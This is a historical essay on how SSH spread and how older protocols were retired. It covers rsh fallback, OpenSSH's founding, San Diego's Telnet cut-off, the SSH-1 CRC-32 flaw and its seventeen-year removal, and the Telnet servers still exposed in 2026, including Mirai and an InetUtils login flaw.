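SSH also handled remote windows better than the programs it replaced, so people who never worried about sniffers could still want it. Many Unix users had X11, a window system that lets a program on a remote computer open windows on the user's screen. SSH set up the X11 connection automatically and carried it inside the encrypted session. It gave the remote machine a random substitute for the secret code that controls access to the screen, and put in the real code only at the user's end. Ylönen explained that users often logged in briefly to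 dozens of machines, and the substitute codes they left behind would be useless after they logged out.

Encryption took some processing time. Ylönen reported that connecting took about a second on a 486 or Pentium computer over a local network, and a few seconds over long distances. A 486 could then transfer 1 to 2 megabits a second with IDEA, the usual encryption method, or about 5 with a faster one. He concluded that even slower machines could fill an Ethernet, but his figures do not support this, because standard Ethernet carried 10 megabits a second. Still, someone typing commands needed only a tiny fraction of the speed SSH offered. SSH could also compress a typical interactive session to about a third of its size, which could make it faster than Telnet over long-distance lines.

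Installation usually took three commands, and by mid-1996 SSH ran on almost every version of Unix. It needed software at both ends, which Thaler and Aboba generally count as an obstacle for a new protocol. But an administrator with a dozen machines controlled both ends of the connections between them and could protect those connections without waiting for anyone else. An administrator at another university could install SSH later and connect to the same machines without any agreement between the two institutions.

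SSH was also free, and Ylönen published the source code. He distributed it from Finland, so people outside the United States could get strong encryption without an American vendor having to export it. The announcement warned Americans that putting a copy on a public server could bring up to 10 years in prison under export law. It also warned that patents might restrict use in some countries, and that even having the software might be illegal in France and Russia.

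In June 1996, someone asked on the Linux developers' mailing list why Telnet did not encrypt passwords. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds (1996), recommended SSH in *Passwords & telnet/ftp*. He mentioned Kerberos as an alternative but called SSH "trivial to set up", sufficient for most people and much less intrusive.

### Falling back to rsh

Early SSH clients could also connect to machines that did not have SSH. If the remote machine refused the SSH connection, the client could warn the user that the session would be unencrypted and then start rsh instead. The December 1995 release already did this, though Ylönen did not mention it in the announcement. In the 1998 version of readconf.c, the fallback was on unless the user or administrator turned it off. The sample configuration in the same file turned it off and included a rule to use rsh for every machine in France, presumably because of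 French law.

SSH therefore had some of the same weakness as SRA, which fell back to cleartext logins when the other side didn't support it. The warning helped, but nobody was there to read it when a script ran overnight. An attacker who could forge a refusal from the server might also have been able to force the client to use rsh. The fallback worked only if the remote machine still accepted rsh connections, so its administrator could prevent it by turning rsh off. The manual page called rsh and rlogin inherently insecure and advised administrators who wanted security to disable them.

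The fallback to rsh made it much easier to move a large organization to SSH. Administrators could change all their scripts from rsh to ssh at once, then install the SSH servers one machine at a time. When the developers of OpenSSH, a later free version, removed the fallback, some administrators objected. In *FallBackToRsh in 3.4p1*, Newton (2002), a security analyst at PMC-Sierra, wrote that it had been useful for moving users to SSH and that replacing all of the company's Telnet and rsh at once was not realistic. Newton suggested keeping the fallback but turning it off by default.

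The subject came up again the following April, when Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, explained that the team did not think a "secure shell" should fall back to an insecure connection. Gaspar (2003), in *rsh fallback*, replied that administrators now had to install SSH servers everywhere before they could change any scripts, which was a "logistical nightmare". Gaspar also wanted the fallback off by default. In the meantime, Gaspar had written a script that tried SSH first and then rsh, but it sometimes mistook a failed command for a failed connection. Removing the option had made OpenSSH safer, but this site still fell back to rsh through the script.

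### Counts of users and sites

Barrett and Silverman gave an estimate of 20,000 users in 50 countries by the end of 1995, less than six months after the release, but did not explain it. Ylönen was getting 150 emails a day asking for help, and in December he founded SSH Communications Security to maintain and sell the software.

Ylönen counted sites rather than users. In March 1996 he put the number at thousands, and by June he said "thousands or tens of thousands". The wide range suggests he was guessing from indirect evidence. The mailing list had about 1,000 addresses, some of which forwarded messages to whole groups. Over about ten days in February, computers in 55 top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses, such as .fi for Finland) visited the SSH web pages, though some of those visitors were probably only curious.

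In October 1997, *SSH Background* in Dr. Dobb's Journal called SSH the de facto standard for encrypted remote login, but many people still logged in without encryption. In late 2000, Barrett and Silverman reported an estimate of more than two million users worldwide. If that estimate and their figure for 1995 are roughly right, the number of users grew a hundredfold in five years, though the internet also grew a great deal.

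These figures don't measure SSH's share of all remote logins, and neither do later internet scans. For *ScanSSH*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) scanned more than two million random internet addresses every month from July 2000. The number of SSH servers rose steadily over the year after they excluded part of the network that seemed to be blocking their scans, but they did not look for Telnet servers. When they tested the scanner on their own research center's network at the University of Michigan, where researchers were working on SSH, 44 of the 62 active machines (71%) ran it.

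### Licenses and the founding of OpenSSH

Ylönen's original terms, preserved in a 2004 copy of *readconf.c*, allowed anyone to use his code "freely for any purpose", as long as they clearly marked modified versions and gave incompatible ones a different name. The terms became stricter after version 1.2.12, which *README.Ylonen* dates to December 1995, the month he founded the company.

Accounts differ on how strict the license terms became. According to OpenBSD's *OpenSSH Project History*, the first new license prohibited versions for Windows or DOS, and later ones required companies to buy an expensive commercial version from Data Fellows. Barrett and Silverman wrote that most uses of the original program were still free, even in companies, as long as nobody sold it or offered it to customers as a service. In 1996, Ylönen himself described SSH as "freely available for non-commercial use",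 which is closer to OpenBSD's account. The terms may also have varied between versions. Either way, developers who wanted to give away a complete operating system for any use could not simply include the latest SSH.

In early 1999, Björn Grönvall found the old free release of SSH and began fixing its bugs, calling the result OSSH. The developers of OpenBSD, a free, security-focused version of Unix, heard about it while preparing their next release. They copied the code on September 26 and started revising it immediately. In October, Bertrand confirmed rumors about the work to a Linux news site and explained that the project had wanted to be sure the program was solid before announcing it (*OpenSSH-1.0*, 1999). OpenSSH came out with OpenBSD 2.6 on December 1, 1999.

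OpenBSD's users now had SSH without installing anything. Other programmers began adapting it for Linux and other versions of Unix almost at once. Miller (2005) wrote in *The OpenSSH project turns five years old* that most free operating systems included OpenSSH within its first year, and that IBM, Apple, HP, Sun and Cisco later put it in their products. FreeBSD was still updating the copy in its own source code in July 2026.

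### Design and defaults

SSH was easy to adopt and later became a default, but it had gained a large following before defaults could have done much to spread it. *OpenSSH's de Raadt*, an article by Gross from early 2002, cited a University of Alberta study published shortly before February 2001. The study found that 17.4% of SSH users had OpenSSH and 80.3% had products from Ylönen's company. Most SSH users at that time were therefore probably using a program that they or their administrator had deliberately installed.

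About a year later, the shares had nearly reversed. The OpenSSH developers scanned 2.4 million random addresses and found that 59.4% of the SSH servers ran OpenSSH and 37.3% ran the company's products. The protocol's design cannot explain this change, because both programs used the same protocols. Theo de Raadt, the leader of OpenBSD, gave several reasons, including that most major Linux distributions now installed OpenSSH by default. He also mentioned a security hole in the company's software and a dispute in which Ylönen had tried to stop the project from using the SSH name. Ylönen did not answer Gross's requests for comment. The figures came from one of the two competitors and measure only which version of SSH people ran, and some of the change came from existing SSH users who switched versions.

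From SSH and seven other case studies, Thaler and Aboba concluded that a new protocol's early success depends mainly on meeting a real need and being useful to early adopters before everyone else has it. When competing proposals are similar on these points, freely available code matters a great deal. Technical quality and security matter less at first, and they rated SSH-1's technical design only "fair". Their evidence is limited because they studied protocols whose fate they already knew and included only enough cases to support their conclusions. Their account of SSH also omits its inclusion in operating systems, which was important by 2008.

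SSH's design is probably why it spread past the point where Kerberos and S/KEY had stalled. SSH protected the whole session, and a single administrator could install it without giving users much extra work. Operating systems then included it by default, which brought it to people who would never have looked for it and made it more likely that any Unix machine they wanted to reach would accept it. But including a secure program did not guarantee that people would use it. FreeBSD's developers had included encrypted Telnet hoping to make it standard, and SSH became the standard instead.

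Commercial Unix took longer. In early 2002, de Raadt was still waiting for Sun to include a version of OpenSSH in Solaris, the successor to SunOS. He predicted that Telnet would become "a legacy protocol" when that happened.

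## Switching off old versions in San Diego and in SSH itself

By the time de Raadt made that prediction, some computer centers had shut Telnet off on their own machines. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, where Shimomura worked, did so by announcing a date and keeping to it. SSH's developers also had an old protocol to retire. SSH-1 had a serious flaw, and SSH-2, which was incompatible with it, was meant to replace it. The developers supported both versions without setting an end date, and OpenSSH removed its last SSH-1 code in October 2017.

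### A cut-off date in San Diego

The San Diego Supercomputer Center had thousands of users and few support staff. Most users worked for other institutions around the world, on networks the center did not control. Staff reviewed each year's security incidents from 1994 to 1997 and found that intruders most often got into accounts by running sniffers at the users' home institutions. According to the center's *Eliminating Plaintext Passwords on Your Network*, sniffers at other sites caused almost all of the center's significant incidents in 1997. Better security on the center's own network would not have stopped these sniffers.

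Singer (2001), a security manager at the center, wrote in *No Plaintext Passwords* that staff next began offering SSH and Kerberos and let users choose between them. They set up a way to run FTP through an SSH connection. They also bought 5,000 copies of SecureCRT, an SSH client for Windows, and several hundred copies of a Macintosh client, and gave them to users who needed them. Then they announced that cleartext access would end in nine months. They emailed every user, repeated the news in login messages, and sent reminders, all with links to instructions.

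On the scheduled date, they cut off Telnet, rlogin and FTP using TCP Wrappers, a program that checks each incoming connection before passing it on. Anyone who tried one of the old protocols got a refusal with an explanation and a web address. People who had ignored nine months of email therefore found out about SSH when they needed it, before they had typed a password. The center's public FTP server, however, refused users only after they had entered a password, so a sniffer could still record it.

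Most users had already switched by then, and only about 20 called the help desk. When staff asked one user about the notices, the user replied, "I never read those things. They never say anything useful."

The process took about two years. Singer wrote in November 2001 that the first cut-offs had happened about three years earlier and the last about a year earlier, so roughly late 1998 and late 2000. Email was among the last services to change. In the spring of 2000, staff listed every mail program they had to support and the safe login methods it offered, and found a combination of methods that covered them all. They turned off cleartext mail six months later. A few older systems still accepted cleartext passwords in 2001, but only from the center's trusted networks. Singer attributed the long timetable partly to missing technology and partly to the need to ensure users could manage the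 change.

Before each cut-off, staff also made sure that the managers knew about it and were comfortable with the new software. When an angry researcher called the director to complain about losing Telnet, the director could reply, "I'm able to use it, why can't you?" Staff sometimes told reluctant researchers that their biggest rival had installed SSH without trouble, and offered to have one of the rival's students come over and help.

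Singer reported that, as far as staff knew, no intruder had gained administrator access to the center's managed systems for more than two years. The cut-off was only one possible reason, since the center also patched quickly and controlled its configurations closely. The 20 calls are better evidence about disruption, and they suggest that a deadline causes very little if users already have a working replacement.

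### Two-hopping and other gaps

The center could refuse Telnet connections to its own machines, but it could not control how users reached the machine they connected from. Suppose a user's desktop computer, A, has no SSH client. The user logs in to another computer, B, over Telnet, and then uses SSH to get from B to San Diego. The San Diego password they type at A crosses the network to B in cleartext, and SSH encrypts it only from there. An intruder with a sniffer between A and B can record the password and use it to log in over SSH, and the server in San Diego receives only an encrypted connection and a correct password.

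Singer called this "two-hopping" and considered it the center's biggest remaining problem. Some users went through several machines before they reached one with SSH. Staff sometimes alerted the user and the other site's administrators and changed the password, but the same thing happened again a few days later. Users complained that SSH was too hard to install or that they did not have $15 for a copy, although free versions existed by 2001. One user regularly used Telnet to reach a machine of their own, then SSH to reach San Diego and two other sites. An intruder broke into that machine through an unpatched hole and installed a sniffer, which recorded passwords for several sites.

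The center also left some data unencrypted on purpose. Some researchers transferred terabytes of published data and did not mind who read it, and at one point they found that encryption made transfers take four times as long. The center gave them versions of FTP that protected the password but sent the files in cleartext.

The Computer Graphics Laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) blocked outside connections over the old protocols in stages. *Enhanced Security Measures at the CGL*, dated October 20, 1998, told users that a computer called socrates would refuse Telnet, rlogin and rsh connections from outside the university after December 1. The laboratory extended the rule to all its computers on April 9, 2001. People on the campus network could still use the old protocols, although the laboratory wanted to eliminate them eventually.

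This protected the most exposed connections first and spared people on campus from changing. But in its notice, the laboratory blamed most successful break-ins on cleartext passwords crossing the internet and the university's own backbone network, so the exemption left part of the problem in place.

### The flaw in SSH-1

When Singer's article appeared, San Diego was still using SSH-1, which by then had a well-known flaw. Its packet checksum, CRC-32, was designed to catch accidental errors and is poor protection against deliberate changes. If *x* is a message and *d* marks the bits an attacker wants to flip, then CRC(*x* ⊕ *d*) = CRC(*x*) ⊕ *L*(*d*), where ⊕ means flipping the marked bits. Anyone can calculate *L*(*d*) from *d* alone. An attacker can therefore work out how a change will affect the checksum without knowing the whole message, and make further changes to compensate.

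*An attack on CRC-32 integrity checks of encrypted channels* (Futoransky, Kargieman and Pacetti, 1998) showed how to exploit SSH-1's integrity check to insert commands into an encrypted session, however the user had logged in. CERT Coordination Center's *Weak CRC allows packet injection into SSH sessions encrypted with block ciphers* (2001) listed the conditions for the attack. The attacker had to be able to intercept or hijack the connection and had to know some of the text and its encrypted form, and the session could not be using compression. A sniffer that only recorded traffic was not enough, so SSH-1 was still much safer than Telnet. But SSH was also supposed to stop people from taking over sessions after login, and this attack could defeat that protection.

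Developers could not fix the flaw without breaking compatibility with existing SSH-1 software, so they added code that looked for signs of the attack in incoming packets. In February 2001, Core Security's *SSH1 CRC-32 Compensation Attack Detector Vulnerability* (2001) announced that Michal Zalewski had found a dangerous hole in this code. One variable had room for only 16 bits when it needed 32, so a very large packet could make the program set aside no memory for its calculations and then write over other parts of its memory. An attacker could use this to run their own code on the server without logging in.

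The vulnerability was in most SSH-1 software then in use, including OpenSSH before version 2.3.0. Ylönen's company told Core Security that SSH-1 was deprecated and unsupported and that customers should upgrade to SSH-2, but it still fixed the vulnerability in SSH-1.

SSH-2 replaced the checksum with a method that depends on a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot calculate the right value for a changed packet. It also let developers avoid RSA, which was still under patent in some countries. An Internet Engineering Task Force group began work on SSH-2 in 1997, according to OpenBSD's history of SSH.

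### More SSH-2 and almost as much SSH-1

Starting in July 2000, Provos and Honeyman ran scans to find out how far SSH-2 had spread. An SSH server starts each connection by sending a version number, so they did not have to log in. A server that sends 1.5 accepts only SSH-1, one that sends 2.0 accepts only SSH-2, and one that sends 1.99 accepts both.

The share of SSH servers that supported SSH-2 rose from about 15% in July 2000 to almost 50% in June 2001. Roughly nine-tenths of that increase came from servers that still accepted SSH-1. The share that accepted both versions rose from 8% to 40%, while the share that supported only SSH-2 rose from 7% to just 10%.

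The table below shows the calculated number of servers that accepted SSH-1 at each date. It also includes a later scan from OpenSSH's *Statistics from the current scan results* (2008).

| Date of scan | SSH-1 only | Both versions | SSH-2 only | Total accepting SSH-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | 85% | 8% | 7% | 93% |
| June 2001 | about 50% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| July 2008 | 3% | 33% | 64% | 36% |

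In the first year, the share of servers accepting SSH-1 fell by only three points. The total number of SSH servers was growing, and 4% growth would have been enough to increase the number accepting SSH-1.

Provos and Honeyman attributed most of the increase in SSH-2 to OpenSSH. SSH-2 servers running OpenSSH rose from 1.7% to 30% of all SSH servers over the year. OpenSSH could handle both versions, and its instructions to administrators were to allow both. In May 2000, someone asked about SSH-2 on the developers' mailing list. Markus Friedl, who had written most of the new code, first replied, "why do you want SSH2?" He then explained how to turn it on with the setting "Protocol 2,1", which puts SSH-2 first and keeps SSH-1 as the alternative (Friedl, 2000, *Status of SSH 2.0 protocol support*).

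This made sense at the time. A server that refused SSH-1 in 2000 would have locked out most people who used SSH. San Diego had set a firm deadline for ending Telnet, but it stayed with SSH-1 because some of its users' systems had no SSH-2 client until shortly before Singer's article.

### Why fallback preserves the old weakness

If a server accepts both versions, an attacker can choose the weaker one. Even if every legitimate user has moved to SSH-2, the attacker can still connect with SSH-1 and send the oversized packet that exploits the hole in the detection code. To prevent this, the administrator has to fix the bug or turn SSH-1 off.

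An attacker who controls the network path can also force someone else to use the weaker version, which is called a downgrade attack. Suppose a client prefers SSH-2 but also accepts SSH-1, and the server sends 1.99. The attacker changes this to 1.5 before encryption starts. The client then treats the server as supporting only SSH-1 and starts an SSH-1 session, which the attacker can try to tamper with.

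SSH-2 defends against such changes by having the two programs check during the key exchange that they saw the same version numbers. But programs that have already fallen back to SSH-1 never run this SSH-2 check. PuTTY, a popular free SSH client for Windows, stopped falling back automatically for this reason, according to its developers. They wrote that people should treat SSH-1 as a separate and insecure protocol, like Telnet, and use it only if they explicitly ask for it.

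PuTTY's developers made SSH-2 the default in October 2002 but kept the fallback to SSH-1. Twelve years later, in November 2014, they changed the default to "SSH-2 only". Nevins (2016) then removed the fallback option in *Stop supporting fallback between SSH versions* and expected most users to notice no difference. People with old equipment could still use SSH-1, but they had to select it deliberately.

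The same problem affects TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of TLS on the web, counts a site as offering obsolete versions even if it prefers the newest one, because keeping the old ones may leave the site open to downgrade attacks.

Fallback also delays removal by hiding who still needs the old version. San Diego's cut-off forced the remaining Telnet users to switch, and those who could not manage it called the help desk. When a program falls back without warning, an outdated client keeps working and its user has no reason to replace it. An administrator who wants to turn off the old version must either search the server's logs to find out who would lose access or turn it off and wait for complaints.

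### Lists of vulnerable servers at Michigan

Provos and Honeyman also used their scanner to get SSH servers fixed at the University of Michigan. They scanned about 400,000 of the university's addresses every day and found about 2,300 machines running SSH. In February 2001, when the hole in the detection code became public, 90% of these machines had known security problems. Provos and Honeyman sent each network's administrators a list of their vulnerable machines. Two months later, the share had fallen below 20%.

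As security researchers, they thought two months was a long time, but it did not surprise them at a large university. It was fast compared with the removal of SSH-1. The lists probably helped because they identified the machines each administrator needed to fix, whereas CERT's 1994 advisory was addressed to everyone. But the hole also got a lot of publicity, and no comparable group of administrators went without a list, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the lists.

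The administrators' job was also easier than retiring a protocol, because they could install a repaired version of the same program without breaking anyone's client. A server running OpenSSH 2.3.0 no longer had the hole but could still accept SSH-1, which had the flaw from 1998.

### Seventeen years to remove SSH-1

SSH-2 became widely available in the middle of 2000. Miller's *ANNOUNCE* (2000) introduced the first stable OpenSSH with SSH-2 for systems other than OpenBSD on May 9, and OpenBSD's own release followed on June 15. The developers turned SSH-1 off by default almost ten years after the June release, in OpenSSH's *release 5.4* (2010) on March 8. In 2015 they stopped including it in default builds. They removed it from the server in OpenSSH's *release 7.4* (2016) on December 19, and from the client in OpenSSH's *release 7.6* (2017) on October 3. By then, SSH-2 had been available for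 more than seventeen years, and nineteen years had passed since Futoransky and colleagues described the flaw.

One could argue for a later starting date, since for much of 2001 San Diego still lacked some of the clients it needed, but that would shorten the delay by only about a year.

By July 2008, about 65% of OpenSSH servers accepted only SSH-2, although OpenSSH still allowed SSH-1 by default. Some administrators had presumably changed the setting themselves, but many got the change from their operating system's supplier. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, turned SSH-1 off by default in 2007, according to Red Hat's *The server-side SSH-1 protocol removal from RHEL 7.4*.

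The developers finally set a timetable in May 2016, when Miller (2016) announced in *An update on SSH protocol 1* that they would remove the server code in August and the rest of the SSH-1 code in June 2017. Miller called SSH-1 a "cryptographic trainwreck" and explained that the old code gave attackers more to work with and made OpenSSH harder to maintain. The earlier steps had gone more smoothly than Miller had hoped even in the best case. Each removal came about four months late.

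Miller acknowledged that some people might be left with SSH-1 machines and no supported client, but thought that more than ten years was enough time. These people were mostly a different group from those whose old clients still connected to modern servers. An administrator can usually install a new client, but a router or other device that accepts only SSH-1 may never get an update. In the 2008 scan, nearly half of the servers that accepted only SSH-1 were Cisco equipment. This helps explain why the developers removed the server code first. Red Hat also removed the server code but kept SSH-1 in its client so that customers could still reach old machines. In *stable NEWS*, the Debian project, which produces a free Linux system, directed users to a separate package with an SSH-1 client, for use only if they had no alternative, and told them to ask the old machine's administrator or vendor to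 upgrade it.

The OpenSSH developers could not have copied San Diego's method exactly. They did not run the servers or have a list of users, and anyone who disliked a change could keep an older release. An early cut-off might also have sent some people back to Telnet. That risk was a strong reason to support both versions in 2000 and 2001. It was a much weaker one by 2008, when only 3% of servers still lacked SSH-2, and it was never a reason to leave SSH-1 on for people who did not need it. The developers could have turned SSH-1 off by default years earlier and let anyone who needed it turn it back on, as they did in 2010.

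Removing code from a new release also does not remove it from machines that run older ones. *Understanding SSH* (Gasser, 2013) describes several scans, and the last large one found 12 million SSH hosts and collected 984,000 SSH-1 host keys from them. That suggests about 8% of the hosts still accepted SSH-1, nearly three years after OpenSSH had disabled it by default. *OpenSSH deployment trivia* (2026), a mailing list discussion, reports that in February 2026 an internet search engine listed 6,783,467 servers running OpenSSH 7.4, released in 2016, and only 104,510 running version 10.2. Release 7.4 was the first without SSH-1 in the server, so these machines at least no longer accept it.

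Later removals from OpenSSH have been no faster. SSH-2 originally used the DSA signature method to avoid the RSA patent. The developers disabled DSA by default in 2015 and removed it in April 2025, according to release notes from OpenSSH (2025). Those two steps were about ten years apart, compared with seven and a half for SSH-1.

SSH is now changing again, to key-agreement methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, examined 1.52 million SSH servers on a single day in February 2026 and found that 45.2% offered at least one such method. Because a server counted even if all its other methods were old, the figure shows how many servers can use the new methods, but not how many have stopped accepting the old ones. The same was true of the figures for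 the rise of SSH-2 in 2001.

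## Telnet servers still in use in 2026

The OpenSSH developers could delete SSH-1 from their own program, but nobody could delete Telnet from all the equipment that many different manufacturers had built it into. Shadowserver, an organization that scans the internet for security problems, found almost 800,000 internet addresses still responding like Telnet servers in late January 2026, more than thirty years after the release of SSH. *Nearly 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (Gatlan, 2026) lists over 380,000 in Asia, almost 170,000 in South America and just over 100,000 in Europe.

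Gatlan wrote because attackers had started exploiting a hole in the Telnet server from GNU InetUtils, a free software collection. ITdaily's *Critical vulnerability affects nearly 800,000 Telnet servers* wrongly treated all 800,000 as vulnerable. Censys' *January 27 Advisory* (2026) found only 3,130 hosts whose greeting looked like that of the affected program, about 0.4% of Shadowserver's total.

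### Why the counts differ

The crudest way to count Telnet servers is to try port 23, Telnet's usual port, on every address and see which ones respond. The security company Rapid7 did this in 2016 and found 14.8 million, according to Softpedia's *SSH adoption is gaining ground over Telnet* (2016). But an open port may have a different service behind it, or no real service at all. *National Exposure Index* (Rudis, Beardsley and colleagues, 2017) found that, in a single large block, addresses belonging to 57 organizations responded on all 30 ports tested. Some of these organizations protect customers from floods of traffic, and their equipment responds to every connection attempt.

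Shadowserver's *MEDIUM*, the description of its Telnet report, has a narrower definition that covers only hosts with Telnet running on port 23. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) mentioned that operators had put Telnet servers on other ports, 80 and 443, which normally carry web traffic, to get around firewall rules.

Censys and Shodan are search engines for devices connected to the internet. In 2020, Censys scanned every address daily, while Shodan took about two weeks because it tried more ports and collected more information, according to *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020). In two weeks, a home router may change its address and be listed twice, or be unplugged and stay listed. Censys' *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data* reported that 92% of the services Censys listed were actually there, compared with 68% of Shodan's.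 Censys was comparing itself with a competitor, but outdated entries are still a problem for anyone using these search engines to count devices.

The number of hosts a scan finds also depends on the scanner's location. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned from seven networks and found that a single location missed between 8.3% and 18.2% of SSH hosts on average. No outside scan reaches equipment behind a firewall, so all these figures leave out Telnet on private networks.

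| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Rapid7, in Softpedia | Addresses with port 23 open | 14.8 million |
| 2017 | Rudis and colleagues | Addresses with port 23 open | 10.0 million |
| 2020 | Rapid7 | Telnet "nodes" | 2.8 million |
| January 2026 | Shadowserver, in Gatlan | Addresses with Telnet fingerprints | nearly 800,000 |
| January 2026 | Censys | Hosts with a greeting like the affected program's | 3,130 |

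The definition of what was counted changed across the first four rows, so they don't show a true 95% fall in ten years. Some of the fall is real, since the 2016 and 2017 counts are comparable and the number fell by a third between them. Rudis and colleagues were almost certain that this happened because internet providers had blocked port 23 after a large attack in 2016 and malware had knocked many of the devices offline. Very little of the drop seems to have come from owners deciding to replace Telnet.

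In 2020, Rapid7 found 17.9 million SSH servers and 2.8 million Telnet servers, a ratio of about six to one. In 2016, the ratio was about three to two. It rose because Rapid7's count of Telnet servers fell much faster than its count of SSH servers, which had been 21.6 million in 2016.

The ratio also varied a lot by country. The United States had 28 SSH servers for each Telnet server, and China had three. China had 734,161 Telnet servers, about three times as many as the United States, but well under half as many SSH servers. The American ratio is probably high partly because the big cloud companies rent out machines that normally run SSH. These ratios don't measure how many logins use each protocol.

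### Who still runs it

Rapid7 could identify the manufacturer of only 14% to 20% of the Telnet servers it found in 2020, depending on which of its figures one uses. Network equipment was by far the most common type among those, with 278,472 servers from Cisco and 108,065 from Huawei. Rapid7 also cited estimates that about 14% of Cisco devices and 11% of Huawei devices still accepted the default login.

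People who work with this equipment gave a similar account in February 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. In a thread headed *Telnetd Vulnerability Report*, someone asked, "Who uses telnet anyway?" Chapman guessed that the largest group was company switches, gateways and routers, and had often been surprised to find Telnet available on a switch. Switches are also easy to forget, and may run in a closet for ten years or more without an update. Swartz, replying to Chapman, added industrial controllers, telemetry units and laboratory instruments. Solar Designer mentioned astronomy services, old computers that hobbyists keep online, and bulletin boards. Hobbyists were still setting up bulletin boards in August 2026, when someone put one on a Casio pocket computer with 8 kilobytes of memory, according to *News about Telnet*, a page on telnet.org.

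Some administrators use Telnet because SSH no longer works with their equipment. When an SSH client drops an old encryption method, it can no longer connect to devices that support nothing newer, but Telnet still can. Weimer complained that the industry now considers an unprotected channel safer than one that uses an outdated method. Removing old methods made SSH safer for most people, but it may have sent a few administrators back to Telnet.

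Ordinary computers make up less of this population because their operating systems, at different times, stopped providing Telnet by default. By 2020, according to Rapid7, current versions of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux no longer included even a Telnet client by default. Gentoo Linux leaves the Telnet server out of its InetUtils package by default (Gentoo, *inetutils*, 2026). In *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory*, Josefsson (2026) reports having to install the server and edit a settings file before it would run on a Linux laptop.

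These systems no longer use Telnet by default, but they still offer it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24061* shows that Debian's current releases still include InetUtils, which also contains rsh and its server. Users can install the old protocols with a few commands, whereas the owner of a network switch gets whatever the manufacturer put in it.

### The case for keeping Telnet

Lyndon Nerenberg, who had more than 40 years' experience, defended Telnet in the oss-security thread. Nerenberg argued that Telnet only provides a terminal over a network, and that whoever writes the server decides what happens next, which may or may not be starting a login program. At home, Nerenberg used Telnet to control devices including a television, two laser printers, two oscilloscopes and three radio transceivers. Almost none of them support logins. They are insecure by design, and Nerenberg protected them by putting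 them on networks that only the right people could reach.

Nerenberg also used Telnet features that SSH lacks. One option lets a user control the individual signal lines of a serial port on a remote device. Another lets the user correct a line of text before sending it, which helps when an instrument has no editing of its own. Nerenberg agreed that using Telnet for remote logins was a mistake, but blamed the operator rather than the protocol.

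Veli mostly agreed, but pointed out that industrial sites, including critical infrastructure, still widely use Telnet for that purpose. Their operators also say that the network is isolated. Veli replied that this reasoning "breaks down the moment the air gap is bridged", meaning once anything connects the isolated network to another.

Isolation is reasonable for an oscilloscope in somebody's house. But it has the same weakness as host trust, because one compromised machine on the inside is enough to defeat it. A power company has many more machines and people on the inside than Nerenberg does, and much more to lose. The defense also doesn't apply to Shadowserver's 800,000 addresses, which Shadowserver could not have found if they had been isolated.

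### Mirai and the damage a residue can do

In large enough numbers, neglected devices can harm people who have never used Telnet. In 2016, a self-spreading program called Mirai searched for Telnet servers and tried a very short list of common default user names and passwords on each. When one worked, Mirai took over the device and added it to a botnet, a group of compromised machines that an attacker can control together. According to Rapid7, traffic from these devices knocked Twitter and Netflix offline "practically by accident".

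By 2016, SSH had been available for 21 years and most administrators had switched to it. Their switch did not protect Twitter, because Mirai needed only the devices that still accepted Telnet logins. The owners of those devices had little reason to act, since a video recorder can keep working normally while it takes part in an attack.

Many such devices were still online well after 2016. In January 2020, someone published Telnet logins for more than 515,000 servers, home routers and other devices (Paganini, *Bot list with Telnet credentials for more than 500,000 servers*, 2020). Japan's incident response center found that many of the Japanese machines contacting Telnet ports in late 2025 appeared to be particular groups of video recorders (JPCERT/CC, *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)*, 2026). From January to March 2026, scanners still tried the Telnet port more often than any other,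 and much of the traffic resembled Mirai's (Security Arsenal, *Analyzing FY2025 TSUBAME Data*, 2026).

Mirai logged in with factory passwords rather than sniffing traffic, so encryption would not have stopped it. A device that accepts a factory password over SSH is open to the same attack. Telnet was such a good target because the devices still running it also had factory passwords and no updates. Replacing Telnet would have helped mainly if manufacturers had fixed the passwords at the same time.

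### An eleven-year-old hole

The attacks that Gatlan reported in January 2026 did not need a password. The Telnet server in InetUtils accepts a user name from the client during session setup and passes it to the computer's login program. After a change made in March 2015, the server no longer checked this name properly before passing it on. A stranger could send a specially written name that made the login program skip the password and grant full control of the machine. Kyu Neushwaistein reported the flaw on January 19, 2026, and Josefsson published an advisory with patches the next day. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24061 in the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

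In 2020, Rapid7 reported that Telnet servers had few serious vulnerabilities on record, and suggested that the code stayed fairly clean because it was meant to provide so little security. This flaw was already five years old by then, so a more likely explanation is that few people were still looking for vulnerabilities.

Attackers began using the flaw within a day or so, but on a small scale. The early attacks came from 18 IP addresses over 60 connections, and most attempts to install malware failed (TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks*).

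Josefsson's first recommendation was not to run a Telnet server at all, but few operators seem to have followed it. When researchers disclosed another critical flaw in the same program in March, Censys' *March 18 Advisory* (2026) counted 3,362 hosts with the telltale greeting, slightly more than in January. Many of these hosts may have had the January patch, which can't be detected from the greeting, but they were still running Telnet.

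### The disputed drop of January 14

Six days before Josefsson's advisory, Telnet traffic appeared to fall sharply. GreyNoise, which runs sensors across the internet to record scanning and attacks, had been seeing about 914,000 Telnet sessions a day since the start of December. On January 14, the hourly count fell from 64,722 to 22,460, and then to 11,325 an hour later. The daily average settled at about 373,000, a drop of 59%. In *2026-01-14*, GreyNoise's account of the event, hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) suspected that at least one major North American transit provider, a company that carries traffic between other networks, had begun blocking port 23.

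hrbrmstr and Orbie had some good reasons to suspect that a transit provider was blocking Telnet. The drop was sudden enough to look like a configuration change. Eighteen networks that had each produced more than 50,000 sessions dropped to zero, including the internet providers Cox, Charter and BT. Traffic from Amazon's cloud rose by 78%, which would fit, since big cloud companies often connect directly to other networks without using a transit provider. hrbrmstr and Orbie also speculated that the provider had received early warning of the InetUtils flaw, but said they could not prove it.

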